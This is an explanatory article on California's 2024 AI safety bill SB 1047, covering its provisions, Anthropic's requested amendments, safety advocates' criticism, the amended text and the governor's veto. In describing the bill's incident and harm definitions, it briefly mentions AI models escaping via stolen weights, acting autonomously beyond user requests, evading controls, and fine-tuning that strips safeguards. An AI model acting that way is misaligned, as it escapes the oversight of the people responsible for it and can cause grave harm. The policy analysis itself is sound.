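# AI safety advocates' criticism of Anthropic over California's SB 1047

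## What SB 1047 required before Anthropic intervened

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and it would have let the state sue those that didn't. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models and presents itself as focused on safety, asked legislators to change the bill in July 2024 and gave the amended version qualified support in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Some AI safety advocates have criticized Anthropic ever since, saying it weakened the bill and then did little to save it. Anthropic says it wanted the strongest bill that could become law. Much of the disagreement concerns provisions that were in the bill in early July but had been removed by the end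 of August.

### Sponsors and early passage

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In California, outside organisations can sponsor a bill, which means promoting it and often helping to write it. SB 1047 had three such sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risks; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group working on AI.

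The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. It then went to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose staff revised much of it. The committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the 18 June hearing, explains the changes. The Senate's version exempted developers from most of the bill if they certified, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The staff removed the exemption, so every developer above the threshold had the full set of duties. They also made outside audits compulsory from 2028 and replaced a duty to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a prohibition.

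Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript. The committee then approved the bill by 8 votes to 0, and its three Republicans did not vote, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). One of the eight was Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, the bill's last stop before the Assembly floor. The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 2 July, as the law firm Foley noted, and it went on to Appropriations. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) shows that the version of 3 July stayed current until 19 August, so this is the text Anthropic had when it intervened. It was stricter in several respects than the version the Senate had passed.

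### Covered models and safety plans

The bill applied to "covered models". Under the July wording, which LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024) reproduces, a model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, meaning that it trained the model further on new data, became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The privacy committee's staff estimated in June that the most advanced models of the day had needed about a tenth of the 10^26 operations, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

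Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol (SSP). The SSP was the core of the bill. Following it had to give the developer "reasonable assurance" of not producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The bill specified only that "reasonable assurance" did not mean full or practical certainty.

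The SSP also had to specify the tests the developer would run and the results that would count as sufficient, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing. The tests had to account for the possibility that other people would later fine-tune the model or connect it to tools. The developer had to state the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and make its commitments specific enough for an outsider to tell whether it had kept them.

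The developer had to write its own safety and security protocol (SSP), send a copy to the state and review it every year. No official had to approve the SSP in advance, and the July text did not require the developer to publish it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the finished model could cause a critical harm, put reasonable safeguards in place, and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury within 30 days of release and every year afterwards.

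"Critical harm" had a narrow meaning. It covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model had given precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a crime, of a kind requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if a person did it;
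- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

A harm did not count if the model had only passed on information publicly available elsewhere, or had not materially contributed to other software that caused the harm. The last item on the list was the loosest and gave courts some room for interpretation.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and cloud providers

Developers had to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model behaves), a failure of the controls around a model, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Developers had to report an event only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

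Under the bill's whistleblower provisions, a developer could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner that the company was breaking the rules, or punish them for doing so. The provisions went further than the rest of the bill by also protecting employees with reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model fell below the bill's thresholds and the company had broken no law. Contractors, corporate officers and unpaid safety advisers counted as employees. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who raised one.

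The bill also placed duties on operators of large computing clusters, mostly cloud companies. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to establish who the customer was and how it was paying, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and keep the records for seven years. The operator also had to be able to shut off the customer's computing resources. Cluster operators and developers who sold access to covered models had to publish uniform price schedules and avoid unlawful discrimination in whom they served and at what price. These pricing rules served the bill's aim of widening access to AI more than its aim of preventing catastrophes. CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups, was also meant to widen access.

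### The new regulator and the power to sue

The bill would create a Frontier Model Division (FMD) inside California's Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board, to oversee all this. Its staff would review the yearly certifications, publish summaries of them along with anonymised incident reports, and advise the attorney general on possible violations. They would also issue standards and guidance, which developers had to "consider". From 2027 the FMD could raise or lower the computing thresholds by regulation, but only the legislature could change the $100 million figure. Fees on developers would fund the division's work.

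The attorney general was the main enforcer and could sue a developer for breaching any of these duties. An inadequate SSP was itself a violation, so the state could sue before any harm occurred, which people in the debate called pre-harm enforcement. For violations from 2026 onward, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for any subsequent one. For a model just above the cost threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million.

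A court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or if it posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm could be far less than catastrophic. If a developer had a poor safety plan but there was no harm or imminent threat, the state's main remedy was a fine. A catch-all clause allowing "any other relief" the court thought appropriate might have given courts slightly more room. Descriptions of the July bill as letting California shut down models over bad paperwork alone overstate what it allowed.

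Safety advocates valued even this limited power because of the kind of harm the bill addressed. Ordinary liability law makes companies pay for damage after it happens, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make them careful. That works badly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and compensation does little for people who have been killed. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented a related argument from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The center argued that AI advances faster than legislatures act and that dangerous models can spread quickly once they exist, so rules adopted only after concrete harm will almost certainly come too late. The staff also quoted a June 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid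 effective oversight.

### What opponents feared

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the requirements vague and in places technically infeasible, and pointed out that the perjury clause exposed executives to criminal liability. It thought the state should regulate dangerous uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and it objected most to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, predicted that the bill would entrench the largest companies and disadvantage new ones.

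The committee's staff rejected most of this, calling the bill's demands "not onerous" and close to what leading developers already claimed to do. But Orrick (2024), a law firm advising the industry, told clients in July to expect "substantial compliance obligations". The two descriptions are partly compatible, since a company may find it easy to announce a practice but hard to prove under penalty of perjury that it follows it.

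The staff's analysis supported the critics on one point. The bill held the original developer responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed for the smallest covered model. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on some 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while OpenAI's documentation indicated that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour with roughly 200,000. A very small amount of extra training might therefore undo the safeguards on a carefully tested model. The staff's answer was to let the FMD revise the limit from 2027, which left developers with the problem until then.

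The difficulty was worst for companies that release model weights for anyone to download, because they cannot supervise or recall the copies. The June amendments clarified that the shutdown duty covered only copies a developer controlled, but developers still had to consider what others might do with the model.

### Where the large AI companies stood

Meta, whose Llama models anyone could download, was the most openly hostile of the large developers. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would make AI "less safe", endanger the open models that startups relied on, and depend on standards that did not exist, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. Google also objected. OpenAI took no public position until August, when it opposed the bill. The privacy committee's June list of supporters and opponents did not name any of the three companies, but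 its opponents included trade associations to which Google and Meta belonged, such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

Advocates had reason to expect something different from Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 with the stated mission of helping the world get safely through the arrival of very powerful AI. In May 2023 Amodei signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two months later he told a US Senate subcommittee that a lack of knowledge keeps most people from carrying out a large biological attack, and that AI systems might be able to supply that knowledge within two to three years. He asked Congress to set up testing and auditing for powerful new models.

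In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first document of its kind from a major developer. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and set safeguards for each. Anthropic committed to test its models for these capabilities and to pause training or release if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. An SSP under SB 1047 would have contained much the same things: tests, results that trigger action, safeguards, and conditions for stopping. To people who had followed both documents, the bill looked like an attempt to make Anthropic's practice compulsory for its competitors.

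However, Anthropic could rewrite its own policy whenever it chose, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. An SSP had to meet a standard set by statute, and the attorney general could sue over one that fell short. A company could sincerely believe in its own safety policy and still not want a new state agency and a court to decide whether the policy was good enough. When the privacy committee heard the bill in June, Anthropic was not listed as a supporter or an opponent.

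## July 2024: the amendments Anthropic asked for and the objections to them

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) sent a seven-page letter about SB 1047 to Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, signed the letter, which was headed "Support if amended". This is a formal lobbying position that withholds support from a bill unless legislators make stated changes. The news came out two days later in Axios' *Anthropic weighs in on California AI bill* (2024). On 26 July the weekly AI newsletter Transformer said that Anthropic opposed the bill in its current form.

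Anthropic wrote that it would not support SB 1047 as it stood but would support it if legislators made every change on its list. If they made only some, it "may or may not support the bill". It labelled some of the changes as minor but did not say how many of the others would be enough. Wiener could therefore accept most of the changes and still not get Anthropic's support.

### The deterrence model

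Anthropic agreed with the bill's sponsors about the danger. In its letter, it wrote that AI systems were strongly likely to be capable of catastrophic harm soon, that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk, and that regulation should provide them. The company had already applied its own Responsible Scaling Policy to two major product launches, and it considered such a policy a reasonable burden for anyone who could spend $100 million on training a model. It therefore accepted that developers should have to write an SSP, but objected to the state deciding what a good one looked like.

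Anthropic's reasons came partly from experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting their policy, which was less than a year old, and applying it to a product for the first time still "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic argued that best practices in such a new field were a subject of original research, and that legislators and officials might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. Companies would then waste effort on ineffective measures, and the industry might get stuck with them.

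Anthropic proposed what it called a deterrence model instead:

1. Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have to write and publish an SSP, but the state would not prescribe its content.
2. Before any harm, the state would enforce only honesty and transparency, by making sure that companies published their SSPs and did not misrepresent how well they followed them.
3. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its SSP had fallen short of best practices in a way that materially contributed, even if somebody else had misused the model.

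Anthropic's proposed duty to publish went further than the July bill, which had no such requirement. Anthropic also accepted some responsibility for misuse by others, the part of the bill the California Chamber of Commerce had objected to most. It argued that no court should blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But an AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic said developers have a duty to look into catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

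Anthropic's detailed list of amendments left the state more power than the three-part outline suggests. The attorney general could still sue before any harm if a developer failed to write, publish or implement an SSP, if it made materially false statements about one, or if there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. A company that published a strict plan and then ignored it would have been breaking the law. Some critics exaggerated by writing as though nothing would be enforceable until people had died.

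But if a company published a weak plan and followed it, the attorney general could not have acted against it until disaster was close. Anthropic presented this latitude as an advantage. It wrote that honest sceptics of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against dangers they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". That sentence astonished one AI safety researcher, since the public would be in peril too.

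The liability clause was also hard to interpret. In the outline, a developer with a defective SSP "should also share liability". In the detailed list, the quality of the SSP would be one factor in deciding whether the developer had taken "reasonable care". Courts already assess reasonable care in negligence cases and can consider a company's safety plan when they do. On that reading, the amendment mostly restated existing law, though it might have made judges and juries pay more attention to the SSP. A widely read commentator on AI policy warned that if victims had to prove a defect in the SSP before they could recover anything, suing would become harder than it already was. Anthropic said it wanted to strengthen and clarify existing liability law, and the detailed wording fits the first reading better, but the letter contained no draft statutory text to settle the question.

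### Harms too large to pay for

The main objection to the deterrence model was that a company cannot pay more than it has. A commenter discussing the letter on an AI safety forum gave the example of a developer worth $5 billion. If its model causes $1 billion of damage, it can pay in full, so liability gives it a proper reason to prevent the damage. If the model causes $400 billion of damage, the developer loses its $5 billion and the victims bear the other $395 billion.

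Suppose the chance of the larger event is 1 percent. The expected harm is 1 percent of $400 billion, or $4 billion. The developer's expected liability is at most 1 percent of $5 billion, or $50 million, which is one eightieth of the expected harm. A developer that cared only about money would spend up to $50 million to remove the risk, even though removing it would be worth $4 billion to society. This ratio depends only on the size of the company and the size of the harm, so it would be the same at any probability. For a company worth $100 billion, it would be a quarter. If the harm left nobody alive to sue, a company of any size would face no liability.

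This is a serious problem for a proposal that Anthropic justified by the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic kept the bill's threshold of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. For the developer in the example, liability works as intended for damage between $500 million and $5 billion, then weakens as the damage grows. The forum participant allowed for one exception. If several billion-dollar disasters came months or years before a much larger one, developers might learn to be careful in time, but they would have no such warning if the first catastrophe were on the largest scale.

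The July bill's penalties were also too small to close this gap. For a model just above the cost threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation was about $10 million, less than the $50 million of expected liability in the example. But the state could seek the penalty for an inadequate plan without waiting for a one-in-a-hundred event, and ordinary liability would still apply on top. Supporters of pre-harm enforcement compared it to fining nuclear plant operators for unsafe practices and prosecuting drunk drivers, even when no harm has occurred.

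Those comparisons help Anthropic's case as well as its critics'. A police officer can measure the alcohol in a driver's blood, but in 2024 there was no comparable test of whether an SSP was good enough. A regulator could still have caught an obviously careless plan. It would have had much more trouble telling a good plan from one that only looked good, and Anthropic did not trust it to make that judgement.

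Another participant in the discussion suggested requiring developers to insure against very large damages. Insurers, with their own money at stake, would charge careless developers more. This would work only if insurers priced the risk accurately and the catastrophe was small enough for them to survive. In the example, a fair premium would be $4 billion, four-fifths of what the developer is worth, so the company would have to reduce the risk drastically or give up the model. That is a reasonable result if the 1 percent estimate is right, but if the estimate is far too high, the insurer has blocked a safe product, as a mistaken regulator might. Anthropic did not ask for an insurance requirement.

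Under the deterrence model, a court would still have to judge an SSP, but only after a catastrophe. An analyst who went through the letter item by item doubted that this was an improvement. The analyst thought that industry was less likely to capture a court than an agency, but that a court would almost certainly have no AI experts. A court would at least know what had gone wrong, though too late to help the victims.

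### Abolishing the Frontier Model Division

Anthropic argued that the state would not need the FMD if it no longer set standards for SSPs. Under its proposal, the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) could instead raise the thresholds for covered models after a public consultation, so that the law covered fewer models. Unlike the FMD, GovOps could not lower the thresholds to cover more.

Anthropic called the FMD's mandate broad yet vague and pointed out that state agencies had no experience building frontier models. It warned that the division, depending on its opinions or political agenda, might harm startups and independent developers as well as the large companies.

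Some people who wanted regulation had the same worry. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, in the podcast episode *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* from shortly before the final vote, recalled being inclined to withdraw tentative support for the bill when revisions seemed to give the division's board too much power. The host said a misguided board could easily have done more harm than good. The commentator who had worried about the liability clause also saw an advantage in abolishing the FMD, reasoning that agencies tend to expand their remit and that the FMD was the most plausible route to overregulation.

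Abolishing the FMD would have left nobody in the state government with the job of reading SSPs, noticing the weak ones and learning how frontier developers work. Journalists, researchers and rival companies would have had to do it from published versions, which developers could redact. Anthropic asked for abolition even though an FMD that collected and studied SSPs without setting standards would have met much of its objection. In June, staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee had recorded Wiener's commitment to keep working on the board's structure and responsibilities, so he might have been open to something like that.

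### Whistleblowers

The July bill protected employees who told the state that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their company had broken no law. Anthropic wanted to protect only reports that a company had made false statements about its safety and security protocol or failed to follow it. Anthropic called the existing language too broad and feared "spurious" whistleblowing that would leak intellectual property or disrupt companies for reasons that had little to do with catastrophe. It also wanted to exclude contractors, because the wording seemed to cover everyone from data labellers to food vendors.

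Under the narrower version, the bill would not have protected an employee who thought the SSP itself was inadequate. Anthropic wrote that it did not mean to limit the protections already in California's Labor Code. But those protections mainly cover reports of lawbreaking, and a company that fully followed a poor SSP would often have broken no law.

Critics found this hard to accept from a company that took catastrophic risk seriously. The analyst who went item by item was struck by the idea that a company should be able to forbid staff to tell the attorney general about a model they reasonably believed to be dangerous. Anthropic's request did reflect a real difficulty, since at least one person in a large company will probably misjudge a model that all their colleagues consider safe. Someone in the discussion replied that companies ignoring justified concerns was a much greater danger than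 employees raising mistaken ones. The analyst suggested limiting the damage a mistaken report could do. The July text already did this to some extent, because it protected disclosures to the attorney general and the Labor Commissioner, and telling a state official is very different from telling the press.

Anthropic's request to narrow protections for employees also fits badly with the rest of its argument. If nobody yet knows what a good safety and security protocol contains, many protocols will have gaps, and the people working on the models are the most likely to notice them. Anthropic would have let the attorney general act on an imminent catastrophic risk, but with no Frontier Model Division and narrower protections for employees, the attorney general would have been less likely to learn of one.

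Anthropic had a better case on contractors. The same analyst agreed that covering them would be costly for no obvious benefit. A company could in theory evade the rules by employing its researchers through a separate firm, but the analyst did not expect any to try.

### Cloud customers, prices and deadlines

Anthropic asked legislators to delete the requirement that cloud companies identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It said this duplicated federal requirements, which it did not name, and had nothing to do with developers' safety. The analyst was willing to drop the checks if the federal rules were secure, but not if they rested on an executive order that the next president could cancel. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a seller of cloud computing, had its own interest in the question. According to one 2025 account, Amazon was concerned about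 the customer checks, while safety-minded Anthropic staff wanted their company to support the bill.

Few safety advocates defended the pricing rules. Anthropic called the rules unrelated to catastrophic risk and warned of unintended effects on the market. The analyst agreed that they should be removed, and feared that they would force anyone who ran a large cluster to sell access to it. The analyst also suspected that they had been included to please Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors.

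Anthropic also wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, arguing that a short deadline would distract the people dealing with it. That is plausible for an ambiguous malfunction but less so for stolen model weights, which a thief could copy many times in two weeks. SB 53, Wiener's 2025 law, generally gives developers 15 days, but only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

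The July text allowed a court to order the deletion of a model. Anthropic proposed "full securing" instead, in which the developer would destroy all but a minimal number of copies of the weights and keep those under high security. Anthropic argued that deletion could destroy an asset that had taken enormous time and resources to create. A surviving copy would also let investigators study what had gone wrong, but somebody could steal it or put it back into use.

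Several of the smaller requests concerned testing and paperwork:

- **Replicable tests.** Anthropic wanted the bill to expect less precision in testing plans. It called SSPs "wet clay" and said no developer could describe every test in full before a training run lasting months. The analyst replied that a company unable to write down a precise procedure probably could not carry one out reliably.
- **Outside testing.** One passage could be read as forbidding outsiders to test a model until somebody had already tested it. The analyst agreed that the wording needed fixing.
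- **Perjury.** Anthropic asked legislators to remove criminal penalties and terms such as "perjury". The analyst expected the clause to matter little in practice but wanted some other means of making companies follow their SSPs.
- **Critical harms.** Anthropic wanted to exclude military and intelligence operations that served US national security objectives, and to delete the loosely worded last item in the definition, which covered other grave harms.

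Anthropic also made a smaller request about fine-tuning. Under the July bill, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became responsible for it once the fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic proposed a threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the July threshold equaled about $30 million of computing. Anthropic's rule would have shifted responsibility away from the original developer sooner for a $100 million model, at $10 million, but later for a $1 billion model, at $100 million. Neither rule addressed the much smaller amounts of fine-tuning that can undo a model's safeguards.

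### How advocates reacted

Many safety advocates were angry or disappointed, but they disagreed about how good the original bill was. The analyst who went through the letter was unsure whether the July bill would do more good than harm, and expected that adopting all of Anthropic's changes would leave a law that did much less of either. Given how dangerous AI might become, the analyst would probably have accepted the risks of the Frontier Model Division (FMD), though without much enthusiasm.

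The commentator quoted earlier was harsher about Anthropic but less hostile to its proposal. The commentator argued that the letter amounted to a different bill, which would require other developers to do what Anthropic was already doing and add no new requirements for Anthropic. Even so, the commentator thought a well-drafted version would deserve support for its transparency rules if the only alternative were no law. The commentator's main objection was political. Anthropic had made a long list of demands late in the process, in a letter that was bound to become public and give opponents useful quotations, and its "may or may not" left it free to reject a compromise. The commentator had also heard from private sources that the letter did not match Anthropic's detailed proposals or what it would actually take to win the company's support, and so advised readers to wait for the final text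 before judging Anthropic.

Anthropic argued that cutting provisions outside what it called the bill's "safety core" would broaden support, because it blamed them for much of the opposition. A poll that Transformer reported that week found that 59 percent of California voters already supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. The resistance came from technology companies, investors and politicians, and Anthropic could not know whether the cuts would win any of them over.

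Others took the letter as evidence about AI companies in general. The Nonlinear Library's *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), an audio version of an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 July, argued that the need for investment forces every leading AI company to pursue profit, whatever its founders intended. It concluded that advocates should treat the companies' policy work as ordinary corporate lobbying. The essay also warned against turning voluntary safety policies into law, which is close to what Anthropic was proposing, because legislators would then start from rules the companies had designed for themselves. In the comments, one reader said the letter undermined Anthropic's whole reason for existing. Another, unsurprised by the letter, claimed that Anthropic opposed regulation more strongly in private than in public, but this commenter's sources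 would not go on the record.

The bill's sponsors were more restrained. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had co-sponsored the bill, listed several of Anthropic's requests in its August *AI Safety Newsletter #40* without criticizing any of them. The newsletter described the main request as removing civil penalties unless a violation led to harm or an imminent risk, and did not mention that Anthropic would have kept penalties for failing to publish or follow an SSP. The sponsors had a practical reason to be polite, since Anthropic was the only large AI developer that had offered to support the bill on any terms.

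## August and September 2024: the amended bill, Anthropic's qualified support and the veto

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 along party lines on 15 August 2024, with amendments that met many of Anthropic's requests. The table compares Anthropic's July requests with the text both houses passed at the end of August (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

### What Anthropic got

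| Anthropic's request | Result | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Make the quality of the SSP a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Adopted | One of four factors, none conclusive |
| Have developers publish a redacted SSP | Adopted | Public redacted copy; full copy for the attorney general on request |
| Drop the pricing rules and the perjury clause | Adopted | Neither appears |
| Allow outside testing before release | Adopted | "Reasonable evaluation" exempt from the pre-release duties |
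| Abolish the FMD | Partly adopted | No FMD, but GovOps issues guidance and binding audit rules |
| Limit enforcement before harm | Partly adopted | Large fines need harm or imminent risk; injunctions do not |
| Ask for less precise testing plans | Partly adopted | Replicable test records due before release, not before training |
| Change the fine-tuning threshold | Partly adopted | $10 million minimum added; 3 × 10^25 operations kept |
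| Replace deletion of models with "full securing" | Partly adopted | No mention of either |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Refused | Reports of unreasonable risk still protected; contractors still covered |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | Refused | Checks kept |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Refused | 72 hours |
| Narrow the definition of critical harm | Refused | Catch-all item kept; no general military exclusion |

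Enforcement changed the most. The July bill had allowed fines for any breach but court orders only for actual harm or an imminent threat. Under the amended bill, a large fine on a developer required actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety, while the attorney general could seek an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) over any violation.

KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* overstated the change to the bill when it said the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. If a company published a careless SSP, the attorney general could still ask a court to make the company fix it. Any death, injury, property damage or theft caused by a violation was also enough to allow a fine, even if the harm wasn't catastrophic.

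The final bill may have been weaker than Anthropic wanted on one point. A company that ignored its own safety and security protocol would have risked an injunction, but no large fine until harm occurred or was imminent. Anthropic had wanted the state to keep enforcing the duty to follow the protocol, but its July letter did not specify remedies, so it is unclear whether the company would have kept the fines.

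The bill also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the negligence standard of what a prudent person would have done. The AI policy blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, considered this a more relaxed standard. He welcomed many of the amendments, including the end of the pricing rules, but found it "rather scary" to reserve serious fines until after large harms, and he thought an injunction would be hard to get. He still called the amended bill the best light-touch bill anyone was going to get. One AI safety researcher expected the loss of the fines to matter less in practice than on paper, because company lawyers would probably frighten most developers into complying anyway.

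The amended bill abolished the FMD but kept some of its work. A Board of Frontier Models, with nine members instead of the five planned in July, would approve guidance and regulations written by GovOps. The guidance was still advisory, but the rules for auditors were binding, and compulsory outside audits would now begin in 2026 instead of 2028. GovOps could also revise the computing thresholds every year, but Zvi expected this to give it little real power to widen the bill's scope, because the separate $100 million minimum was fixed and computing was getting cheaper.

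Wiener said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and believed they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). He also told KQED that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom while California had a large budget deficit. A new state division is easy to cut during a deficit, so Anthropic was probably not the only cause of the FMD's removal.

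"I would not agree to amendments that would make it weak," Wiener added. The final text partly supports his claim. It added earlier audits, public SSPs and wider access to injunctions to the July version, but it also lowered the standard of care and greatly reduced the financial risk for a developer that had not yet hurt anyone.

### Amodei's letter to the governor

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) gave Newsom its view of the amended bill in a letter signed by Amodei. He placed the bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", which fits the table. He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this".

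Amodei saw three main benefits. The bill would require companies to adopt SSPs and be honest about them. Some developers still had no such policy, and nothing stopped the others from misdescribing theirs. The bill would also tie a developer's liability to the quality of its SSP, and it would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk, not only in more powerful models. He expected the cost of compliance to be manageable for a company like Anthropic, and his earlier worry that the bill might hinder innovation had been "greatly reduced".

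His remaining concerns were mostly about how officials might use the law. Auditors would have to check compliance with every requirement, including the vague duty of reasonable care, under rules from GovOps. As far as Amodei understood, this would not bring back unnecessary enforcement before harm, but he found the wording ambiguous. He called the attorney general's power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach". He also listed the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower protections as problems that legislators had left unchanged.

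He argued that rules against catastrophic risk should be as "clean" as possible, because one of the worst things that could happen to the field was for people to associate them with pointless burdens. He believed SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents "underrated this issue until very late in the process".

### The charge of lukewarm support

Amodei did not write in the letter that Anthropic supported the bill or ask Newsom to sign it, and participants in AI safety forums noticed. One pointed out that organisations writing to a California governor about a bill normally put "Support" or "Oppose" in the subject line, and another found advice from advocacy groups suggesting that staff sort letters this way. Anthropic's July letter had included the words "Support if amended", but the August subject line named only the bill and its author. The first commenter concluded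 that Anthropic had not supported SB 1047 at all.

The subject line is weak evidence by itself, because the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also left its position out of the subject line when it wrote to Newsom the next day. But the Chamber opposed the bill and urged him to veto it in its first sentence. Newsom's staff had to read Anthropic's letter closely to learn what the company wanted, and even then they would have found an assessment but no request.

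Critics also thought Anthropic should give the bill more support after Wiener's concessions. Before the letter came out, the researcher who had played down the loss of the fines said it would be devastating if Anthropic still opposed the bill. In August, Zvi wrote in *AI #78* that the company had got most of what it wanted. Anthropic had a technical defence, since legislators had refused several of the changes its July offer depended on.

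Others read the letter more generously. One forum participant, who supported the bill and wished Anthropic would too, suspected that commercial interests had influenced the company's position, but still thought the letter was thoughtful and Anthropic's worry about overeager enforcement was fair. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks* that Anthropic "cautiously supports" the bill while OpenAI opposed it.

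The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, presented the letter as good news. In their press release after the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they wrote that Anthropic believed the bill was "good on balance". They put this statement in a separate sentence after their long list of supporters, which suggests that they did not regard it as a full endorsement.

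When the bill passed, Anthropic declined to comment beyond pointing to Amodei's letter, according to techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. OpenAI also declined to comment beyond pointing to its own letter, which opposed the bill.

### If serious misuse was one to three years away

Amodei told Newsom that AI systems might be open to serious misuse in cyberattacks or biology "in as little as 1-3 years". One forum commenter found this hard to reconcile with Anthropic's opposition to enforcement before harm and to the Frontier Model Division. The commenter argued that the division would have helped the government understand what was going on, and that if the danger was that close, the state needed to start building expertise immediately.

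Anthropic answered that rapid progress makes regulation urgent but also makes detailed rules likely to be wrong. Amodei therefore wanted adaptable regulation first, such as outside auditors, liability, or a duty to have a safety process without the state dictating its content. He thought prescriptive rules like those for aircraft and cars might make sense later, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years", once the industry knew what worked.

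The dates weaken this answer. One to three years from the letter meant August 2025 to August 2027, and even the amended bill did not require GovOps to issue its first guidance until January 2027. If best practices settled between August 2026 and August 2027, legislators would still have to turn them into law and an agency would have to hire people who understood them, so prescriptive rules would probably arrive after the danger Amodei was describing.

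Another commenter tentatively suggested two explanations that would make Anthropic's position coherent. Anthropic might expect that within three years it would have dangerous systems and smaller developers would not, and it might trust itself to contain them, so a state regulator would add little. Or it might expect smaller developers to be close behind. Containing dangerous systems would then require the defence department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies, and a state body would be too weak to help.

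The first explanation depends on the public trusting the company, which is what regulation is meant to avoid. The second is stronger, since California has no intelligence service. But Amodei told Newsom that he doubted Congress would act in time, and gave this as a reason for California to act. He also suggested that the state could draw on federal expertise through guidance from the US AI Safety Institute.

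The commenter who raised the objection also noticed that Amodei wrote about people misusing AI but did not mention systems pursuing harmful goals of their own. Anthropic's July letter had named autonomous destructive behaviour as one of two catastrophic risks. Perhaps Amodei thought a governor would find misuse an easier argument to accept, but he left out one of the main reasons safety advocates wanted the bill.

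### Opponents after the amendments

Anthropic had argued in July that a narrower bill could win broader support. A few people did come to support the bill, including a fellow at a centrist think tank who had previously opposed it, but the main opponents did not.

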